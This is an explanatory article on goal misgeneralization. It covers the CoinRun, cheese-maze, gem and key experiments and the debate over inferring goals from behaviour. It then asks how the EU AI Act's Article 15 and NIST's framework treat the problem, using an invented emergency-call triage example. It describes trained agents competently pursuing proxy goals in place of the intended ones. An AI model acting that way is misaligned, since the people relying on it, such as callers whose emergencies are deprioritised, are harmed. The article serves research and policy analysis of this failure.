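# Goal misgeneralization under robustness rules in AI policy

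## Two ways to fail in a new situation

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skill in a situation unlike those in its training but uses that skill for something its developers did not intend. The name dates from 2022. Laws and official guidance on AI address robustness, accuracy and reliability, meaning whether a system performs as well after conditions change as it did before, but they have no category for goal misgeneralization.

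Suppose developers train a delivery robot on the streets of one town and credit it only when a parcel reaches the right address. People in that town switch on the porch light when they expect a parcel. The robot is then put to work in other towns. In one, snow hides the kerb and the path from its camera, and it turns in circles until someone carries it home. It has lost its skill. In another, everybody leaves the porch light on all night. The robot still drives well, waits for traffic and finds the ramp, but it sets the parcel down on the nearest lit porch, which belongs to a neighbour. It had learned to deliver to lit porches, and nobody had a reason to notice in the first town because the lit porch was at the right address.

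### The terms

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system's training examples come from, and how often each kind occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use, and a situation unlike the training data is *out-of-distribution*. Snow is a distribution shift for the robot, and so is a town full of porch lights. The *intended goal* is what the developers wanted, which here is parcels delivered to the right address. A *proxy* is something that coincided with the intended goal in training but can stop doing so later, as the lit porch did. The *learned goal* is the goal that best describes what the trained system does.

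That last definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), concerns only behaviour and does not require that a system represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. A model is capable of a task in some setting if its developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without further tuning. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, as when the robot's behaviour in the first town fit delivering to addresses and delivering to lit porches equally well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. The paper presents its notion of capability as provisional, and this is the weakest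 part of the definition because "quickly" has no fixed measure.

Training searches a family of functions *f*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and picks one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but behave differently on later data. The training score gives no reason to prefer the better one. The choice depends on the model's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to find some patterns before others) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) predicts that models will often learn the proxy instead of the real goal, because proxies tend to be easier to learn. A proxy may rest on simpler features, as a glowing lamp is easier to find than a house number, or it may turn up more often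 than the real goal does.

Langosco and colleagues give a different formal definition for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They compare two probabilities for the path τ that the system follows in the new environment. The first, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is the probability of that path if the system is an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The second, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), is its probability if the system is a device that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), meaning that the system does badly while appearing to pursue a goal.

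The two definitions give different results for a system that could not have reached the intended goal. Suppose the robot's camera cannot resolve house numbers, but the robot delivers efficiently to lit porches. This is goal misgeneralization by the second definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no quick tuning would let the robot find the address. Their stricter definition is better for judging policy because it distinguishes poor vision from wrong goals.

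### Competence and aim

One experiment shows both failures in a single system. Shah and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a simulated agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. It earned a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down after training, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its rewards.

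Competence and aim are thus separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases.

| | Aimed at the intended goal | Aimed at something else, or at nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | Intended generalization: the robot finds the right address in a new town | Goal misgeneralization: the robot delivers smoothly to a neighbour's lit porch |
| **Not competent** | Capability misgeneralization: the robot sets off for the right address and stalls in the snow | Capability misgeneralization: the robot turns in circles |

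Both cells in the bottom row have the same name because, if behaviour is the only evidence of a goal, a system that flounders gives very little evidence of what its goal was. An observer can tell a right goal from a wrong one with any confidence only in the top row.

The sphere agent also suggests why the distinction matters. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas lost capability leads only to accidents. Those accidents can still be serious, as when a car loses the ability to find its lane. But an incompetent system does not steer towards a bad outcome or work around obstacles to reach it, as a competent system with the wrong goal may.

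### A correct reward and a wrong goal

When a system fails in a new situation, the developers' instructions are often at fault. AI researchers call it *specification gaming* when the designers write down the wrong objective and the system pursues it. Suppose the robot's developers had credited it for every parcel left on a lit porch, perhaps because a light is easier to log than an address. Delivering the parcel to the neighbour would then be the result of their own mistake, and they could correct the scoring rule and train the robot again.

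In goal misgeneralization, the scoring rule is correct, as it was for the robot, which was rewarded only for correct deliveries. Shah and colleagues treat this as the defining difference from failures caused by a faulty scoring rule. Developers therefore have to change either what the system sees in training or its inductive bias. For instance, they can add *disambiguating examples*, cases in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions, such as a delivery to a customer with a dark porch.

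A training set with no dark porches is arguably itself a bad specification, since the developers never really told the robot what they wanted. When no training case separates the two goals, the distinction between a flawed objective and flawed data is partly a matter of labeling. But a proxy goal that does well enough in training can also survive feedback that counts against it. In a simple game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned reward for eating apples but never for picking up shields, which only protected it from monsters. The agent ate some apples in training, so training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. Yet agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

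### Three kinds of robustness

*Adversarial robustness* is resistance to inputs or data that someone has manipulated to cause errors. *Natural robustness* is steady performance under noise and under distribution shift that no attacker caused. *Objective robustness* is continuing to pursue the intended goal under distribution shift. The third term has dropped out of use, but it shows that goal misgeneralization is related to robustness. Langosco and colleagues called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper.

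### Binding law and voluntary guidance

Two documents are the main sources of robustness policy. One is the EU AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for certain others and leaves the rest alone. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a briefing for businesses, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or to be such a product itself, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is to have an intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states, that is among those listed under eight headings, including employment, education and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical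 example. Its provider must comply with Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, and *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The word "appropriate" gives an engineer little guidance. The EU AI Act leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under *Article 40*, once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. Providers may choose another way to comply, but they then have to show that their system meets the requirements. Whoever writes the robustness standard therefore decides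 much of what robustness will mean in practice.

Nobody has finished writing it yet. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The process has also been criticised as opaque, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to make it more transparent.

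*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason for amending the Act. The duties for systems in the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. For now, anyone asking what the Act requires of a system that has learned the wrong goal has to rely on the Act's general wording, because there is no finished standard for robustness.

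The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released on 26 January. It is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use. Its first part describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable", which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats as the base for the others. The second part divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers everything an organisation does about AI risk, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to a particular system at particular stages of its life. Roughly, these three mean working out what could go wrong in the system's setting, testing for it, and acting on the results.

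NIST does not require organisations to follow any of this, and those that do choose the measurements and thresholds that suit their case. NIST is now revising the framework. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* has also begun to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

### A wrong goal as lost performance

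Under both instruments, a wrong learned goal counts, if at all, as a failure to maintain performance when conditions change. This classification is sound. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a specific kind of robustness failure, and Langosco and colleagues class it as a failure of out-of-distribution generalization.

The problem with treating goal misgeneralization as a robustness failure is that the same category includes failures of a different kind. Suppose the software that ranks job applicants was trained on data in which the good candidates also wrote the long cover letters. One spring, every applicant submits a long letter written by a chatbot, and the rankings get worse. At another firm, a new file format scrambles the text, and the same software ranks people more or less at random. Both providers see accuracy fall after a change in conditions. The second provider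 needs a better file reader. The first provider's software reads the text correctly but rewards length, and its accuracy may even fall less, since some good candidates still write at length. An accuracy figure alone does not distinguish the two failures, but a test in which strong candidates write short letters and weak ones write long letters would. The reframing has to be judged by whether a duty of robustness leads anyone to run such a test.

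## The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments built to produce goal misgeneralization used small video games. Langosco and colleagues presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, and the best known uses the game CoinRun. A figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

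The researchers trained their agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin apparently still influenced it slightly.

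They also counted two kinds of failure separately, though both score zero points. They recorded how often the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end on the altered levels.

### To the right or to the wall

Describing the agent as "moving right" is an interpretation, because it might have been heading for the tall wall that had always been beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall would have stopped there or come back to it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right.

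The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current position. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the wall at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just to the left of it, but the actor kept walking past that point. The critic had learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a proxy for that proxy. An actor might therefore go wrong even if its critic had learned the right values.

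The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is written for policymakers, omits this detail. It uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The agent did end up there in ordinary levels, but the permeable wall showed that it was not heading for that spot. Anyone who relied on the report's summary would wrongly predict that the agent stops where the coin used to be.

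### Agents and devices

The formal definition starts with a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. *R* is the intended objective, and in CoinRun it rewards touching the coin. After the environment changes, the agent appears to optimise a reward *R′*, which is called its behavioral objective, or learned goal. For the CoinRun actor, *R′* rewards moving right.

Langosco and colleagues test whether a system is optimising anything by comparing agent and device explanations of its path, an idea they took from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The philosopher Daniel Dennett had observed that people can explain the same system mechanically or by its beliefs and goals, and that they find mechanical explanations more helpful for planets and explanations by beliefs and goals more helpful for animals. Orseau and colleagues expressed this distinction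 mathematically, defining a device as a direct rule from inputs to outputs.

To apply the test, a researcher first lists the rewards that an agent might be pursuing and gives each a prior weight, η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*), for how plausible it is before any behaviour comes in. Each possible device *d* likewise gets a weight η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*). The researcher then works out how probable the observed path τ would be under each candidate. For a device, this means running the rule in the environment. For an agent, a common choice is to let the probability grow exponentially with the reward that the path collects, so that *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) ∝ exp(*R*(τ)). Two weighted sums follow:

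*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ | *d*) η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

When the first sum is larger on average and the intended reward is low, Bayes' rule also indicates which wrong goal the system learned. Given the path τ, the probability of each candidate reward *R* is proportional to *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*).

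Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. One set of paths led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be. The average negative log probability of these paths, where lower means a better explanation, was 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent produced them. Another set wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. For these paths, the averages were 72 for agents and 69 for devices, and the probability of an agent fell to about 7%.

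The formula separates clear cases, but the researchers scripted these paths to be clear. They concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun itself, the evidence is the agent's behaviour and the wall test, and a company with a commercial product would have to rely on the same kinds of evidence.

### Two necessary conditions

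Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise agents tend to memorise action sequences that stop working when anything changes, which is a capability failure. Second, the intended goal must have a proxy that diverges from it in the new setting. The agent did well in training, so whatever it learned must have matched the reward there.

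These conditions are not sufficient, because an agent can learn the right goal even when both hold. An agent trained on the same CoinRun levels could have learned to seek the coin. Which goal the agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias, but also on the data: the failure became much rarer when the researchers randomised the coin's position in some of the training levels.

They call the conditions weak, meaning that almost every real problem meets them. Difficult tasks need varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. They compare goal misgeneralization with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. The comparison makes the idea easier to grasp, but it isn't evidence of how often AI systems will fail this way.

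The first condition creates a problem for robustness policy, because the varied training data a developer uses to get steady performance also lets an agent pursue a wrong goal competently in a new setting. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of games that its designers made diverse to encourage robust generalization, and CoinRun's levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin.

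### Cheese, gems and keys

The other experiments use different proxies. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt this maze to test training methods.

In a second maze, the agent couldn't use position as a clue because it was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random locations. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training reward was the same either way.

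Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation for the agent's apparent preference for colour over shape. The original software shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a training run's chance elements. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

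A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and an agent receives these as separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to find its target mainly through one channel, chosen arbitrarily. An agent that looks for red will pass over a green line that an agent looking for green can find. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so other factors also affected that choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line and found outliers that behaved unlike any of the others, although only the random seed differed.

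Testing one trained model therefore may not show a developer what goal a retrained copy would learn. The researchers doubt that such findings apply in detail to large systems, but they note that checking this would require running hundreds of copies of a frontier model, which is infeasible.

In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Collecting keys may have been an easier goal to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned a reward.

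### The dispute over goals

All these experiments infer a goal from behaviour. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that they conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization, because nobody can tell from the outside what goal a system has learned, if any. The system may just be following a bad rule of thumb. She adds that the demonstrations rely on crude differences between training and test, and that she had found no case of real-world harm.

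Langosco and colleagues had already conceded part of this by accepting that other objectives might explain what their agents did. They reply that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. That is fair if the aim is to prove that the failure exists, but it is not enough to predict the next failure, because "move right" and "move to the wall" led to different behaviour once the wall became permeable.

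The line between goal and capability failures is harder to defend. Hadshar gives the example of an image classifier that learned to classify tumours as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. On more varied photographs it will do badly at diagnosis. Those errors could be described as a goal failure, because it competently detects rulers, or as a capability failure, because it diagnoses poorly. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for systems that learn from labelled examples. They argue that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction, because capability roughly corresponds to knowing how an environment works and the goal roughly corresponds to knowing what it rewards.

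Even there the two overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing a good target takes skill, since the agent has to judge whether and how it can reach the target. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. Researchers also use the label loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization in which the agent gets stuck when the goal or the lava around it moves, although by the definition above, an agent that gets stuck has lost its capability.

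*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more radical objection, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Behavioural measures depend on the researcher's assumptions about goals and agents, and probes of a system's internals depend on how the researcher interprets the internal states. The agent-and-device test is open to this objection because someone has to choose the prior weights, and Orseau and colleagues describe its result as a subjective probability.

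The objection matters less for policy, however. Hadshar also notes that a capable system that behaves as though it had learned the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever its internals look like. A regulator needs to know what the system will do next, and talk of goals is useful to the extent that it helps predict this. The overlap between goal failures and capability failures is a more serious problem because the two call for different repairs.

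### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it pursued the intended goal more often than not. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as that from the fork to the cheese, was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the network would reach the cheese, up from 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, which suggests it had several goals that depended on the situation.

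Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 values was often enough to send the mouse to a spot the researchers chose.

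This partly answers the complaint that only behaviour is observable. But the channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal, and the study did not find a matching mechanism for the corner. The network evidently represented the cheese but still did not pursue it in some mazes, so finding the intended goal inside a system does not guarantee that the system will pursue it.

### Goals learned in sequence

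The experiments so far trained each agent on one task, whereas developers train modern systems in stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier stages affect an agent after later training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze, and then trained most of them to reach a second object. There were 108 of these agents, and another 190 trained with distracting objects present. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, for 100 episodes per pair.

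Training did not require the agents to choose sensibly between unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a player's chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs still predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This supports saying the agents learned goals, at least as a way to predict their behaviour.

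The scores also reflected the agents' earlier training. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the new feature had less influence. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses therefore had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on red crosses alone. Reversing the order of such stages could significantly change the final preferences.

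To predict these effects, Brown and Young describe each object by a list of features φ and each agent by ten numbers *w*. A matrix *S*, which all the agents share, sets how readily each feature gains value and how far it spills over into others. An object's value is

*V*(φ) = φ · *Sw*

and an agent is more likely to choose objects of higher value. Training on a goal with features φ<sub>g</sub> shifts *w* in the direction *S*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub> until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. If *w* starts at zero, any other object φ′ gains value in proportion to φ′ · *SS*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>g</sub>, which measures how similar the two objects are to the network. In the fitted matrix a cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and a diamond 3.5. This fits what the agents did, since those trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses and those trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things.

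The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.151, against 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.204 for a version based only on the last training stage. A version that included both stages but not their order reached 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages far better than guessing did. If the same holds for larger systems, an assessor who examines only the final stage's data will miss some of what the system has learned to pursue.

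That condition is far from certain, because the study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. In these mazes, shape generally guided the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps in part because their agent often could not see the line at all. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference.

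## Article 15 of the EU AI Act

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Article does not mention a system's goals, but a provider whose system competently pursues a wrong goal may still breach it, because the Act defines performance in terms of the system's intended purpose.

### Two triage systems

Two hypothetical systems sort emergency calls into urgent and routine, so that dispatchers know where to send an ambulance first. The example assumes that both count as high-risk, and all the figures are invented. Of every 1,000 calls, 400 are urgent. Callers can choose between an emergency line and a line for routine questions, and most choose correctly. Each system sorts 95% of the calls correctly.

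Then the telephone company installs a new exchange that compresses the sound of every call and routes one region's emergency calls through the routine line. Both systems fall to 70%.

The first system had learned to judge urgency from what callers say, but it can't recognize the compressed speech. It has lost its skill and now missorts 30% of the urgent calls and 30% of the routine ones. The second system recognizes the speech as well as before, but it had learned to sort calls by the line they came in on, and it still does so without error. Quick tuning would make it sort by urgency, so its failure is goal misgeneralization even by Shah and colleagues' stricter definition.

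Engineers often express such a loss as a *robustness gap*, the accuracy under the original conditions minus the accuracy after the shift. Let *M* be the number of urgent calls that a system misses, *F* the number of routine calls that it marks as urgent, and *N* the number of all calls. Then

accuracy = 1 − (*M* + *F*) / *N*

robustness gap = accuracy<sub>original</sub> − accuracy<sub>shifted</sub>

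For both systems the gap is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 calls | Either system before | Lost its skill | Sorts by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls missed (*M*) | 20 | 120 | 280 |
| Routine calls marked urgent (*F*) | 30 | 180 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Robustness gap | – | 25 points | 25 points |
| Cost, if a missed emergency counts 20 times as much as a false alarm | 430 | 2,580 | 5,620 |

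The gaps are equal because accuracy depends only on the sum of *M* and *F*. The system with the wrong goal still does more than twice the damage here, because damage depends on how the errors divide between *M* and *F*.

The second system's errors are also concentrated in one group of calls. The exchange moved 270 calls to the routine line, 260 of them urgent, and the system sorts only 10 of them correctly. It sorts almost 95% of the other 730 correctly, so callers in most of the country notice nothing while one region's emergencies go to the back of the queue. The first system's errors are spread evenly over both groups.

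Neither sign proves that a system has a wrong goal. If the exchange had sent routine calls to the emergency line, the second system would have raised false alarms, which do little harm. A system that has lost its skill can also make mostly one kind of error, for instance by marking every unintelligible call as routine. Playing the same recording on both lines would settle whether the goal is wrong, since only the second system's answer would change.

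*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers should choose their metrics by the system's purpose and the impact of different errors. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should favour precision, the share of selected videos that really are harmless. A system that detects shoplifters may favour recall, the share of shoplifters it catches. In the triage example, recall of urgent calls falls from 95% to 70% in the first system and to 30% in the second. But the second system has higher precision, since 86% of the calls it marks as urgent really are, compared with 61% for the first. A provider who measured only precision would conclude that the second system, which has the wrong goal, had handled the change better.

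### Performance, purpose and objectives

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", whereas engineers often use the word to mean just a test score. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider of the second triage system has written that it sorts calls by urgency, sorting them well by telephone line does not count as performance under the Act.

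The Act also has a term that is closer to a learned goal, "implicit objectives". Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its working "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody has stated but that an observer may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from the training data. Reaching the coin was the explicit objective in CoinRun. Moving right would qualify as an implicit objective, and so would sorting calls by line.

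The guidelines then quote Recital 12, according to which a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose". In their example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help a certain department with certain tasks. The objective is internal to the system, whereas the purpose also depends on outside factors, such as how the company fits the assistant into its workflow. The objective in this example is a means to the purpose. Although the quoted phrase seems to describe goal misgeneralization, the passage does not cover an implicit objective that works against the purpose.

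The guidelines also use a phrase from Recital 12 that describes machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives". In this description, developers set the objective first and the system then learns how to achieve it. Goal misgeneralization happens because training can also determine the objective.

Article 15 does not require an AI system's objectives to match its intended purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to objectives, and the European Commission wrote guidelines to help providers apply this definition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

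### The duties one by one

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and performs consistently "in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 70% is inconsistent on any natural reading, so both triage systems probably breach this requirement. But the paragraph concerns the level of accuracy, which stays consistent if a wrong goal moves errors from one town to another without changing the total.

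Timing is a further difficulty, because the second system meets the duty, as far as anyone can measure, until the new exchange arrives. Since the duty covers design and development, a regulator could argue that the system was badly designed from the day of sale, but would need a test that separated urgency from the telephone line. Recital 74 of the Act ties the appropriate level of robustness to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The reference to intended purpose helps the regulator, but the provider can argue that, with the robustness standard unfinished, the acknowledged state of the art does not yet include searching for wrong goals.

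The Act also does not specify how large a fall in performance is too large. Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. They would tolerate less deviation where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions, and an emergency line surely belongs in the same category.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so no provider can breach it. It could still matter a good deal, because the second triage system would get a perfect score on a benchmark in which every urgent call came in on the emergency line.

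Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The second provider can truthfully declare 95%. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before sale, but the definition does not require testing under changed conditions. A provider breaches paragraph 3 by omitting or misstating the figure, and a wrong goal in the system causes neither. The declaration is useful mainly to the ambulance service, which can compare it with the system's later performance. If the provider also declared recall for urgent calls, the service would see a fall of 65 points instead of 25.

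Paragraph 4 contains the main robustness duty, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, in particular those due to interaction with people or other systems. A telephone exchange is another system, and a change in how it routes calls is arguably an inconsistency in the environment. The wrong goal is less clearly an error or fault within the system. Those words fit a corrupted file or a dropped connection, where something departs from its design, but the second triage system runs exactly as training left it.

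Recital 75 is broader than Article 15. Under the recital, high-risk AI systems should be resilient to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations in the system or its environment (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*). Its examples include "unexpected situations", which Article 15 leaves out. A habit of sorting by line is a limitation of the system, and the rerouting is an unexpected situation. But a recital explains the provisions of an EU law and cannot add a duty they do not contain, so a regulator would have to argue that Recital 75 shows what "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in Article 15 already meant.

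Paragraph 4 also suggests measures such as redundancy, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. A second copy of the triage model would take over if a server failed, but it would also sort by line. A backup helps against a wrong goal only if it works differently from the original, for example by searching transcripts for words such as "unconscious".

Fail-safe plans are more promising. The recital, as given on ai-act-law.eu, describes them as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. In the first triage system, the compressed sound might trigger such a mechanism. The second system shows no anomaly in its own operation, but a boundary on its inputs could stop it, because the share of calls arriving on the emergency line falls from 41% to 14%. This would work even if nobody knew what the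 system had learned, provided somebody had thought to monitor that share.

The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the second triage system learned from dispatch records. Emergencies on the routine line would get a late ambulance or none, so few records would confirm them as emergencies, and training on those records would strengthen the system's prediction that the routine line is never urgent. A provider who allowed this would probably breach the duty. The duty does not cover the original mistake or a system that stops learning before it is sold.

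Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It would apply if a private clinic discovered how the second system works and forwarded its patients' routine calls to the emergency line, but not if the telephone company's new exchange exposed the same weakness, since nobody would be attacking the system. The paragraph's list of threats ends with "model flaws", which could be read to include a wrong goal, but the list elaborates a duty of cybersecurity, so a court would be stretching it to cover a flaw that no attacker had used.

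### Why a wrong goal would breach Article 15

The best argument for coverage starts from the definition of performance. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. The provider has declared that purpose to be sorting calls by urgency. The second system stops achieving it when the telephone company changes its exchange, which happens within the lifecycle. The Article does not make the cause of the failure relevant, so the provider cannot defend the system on the ground that it is very good at sorting by line.

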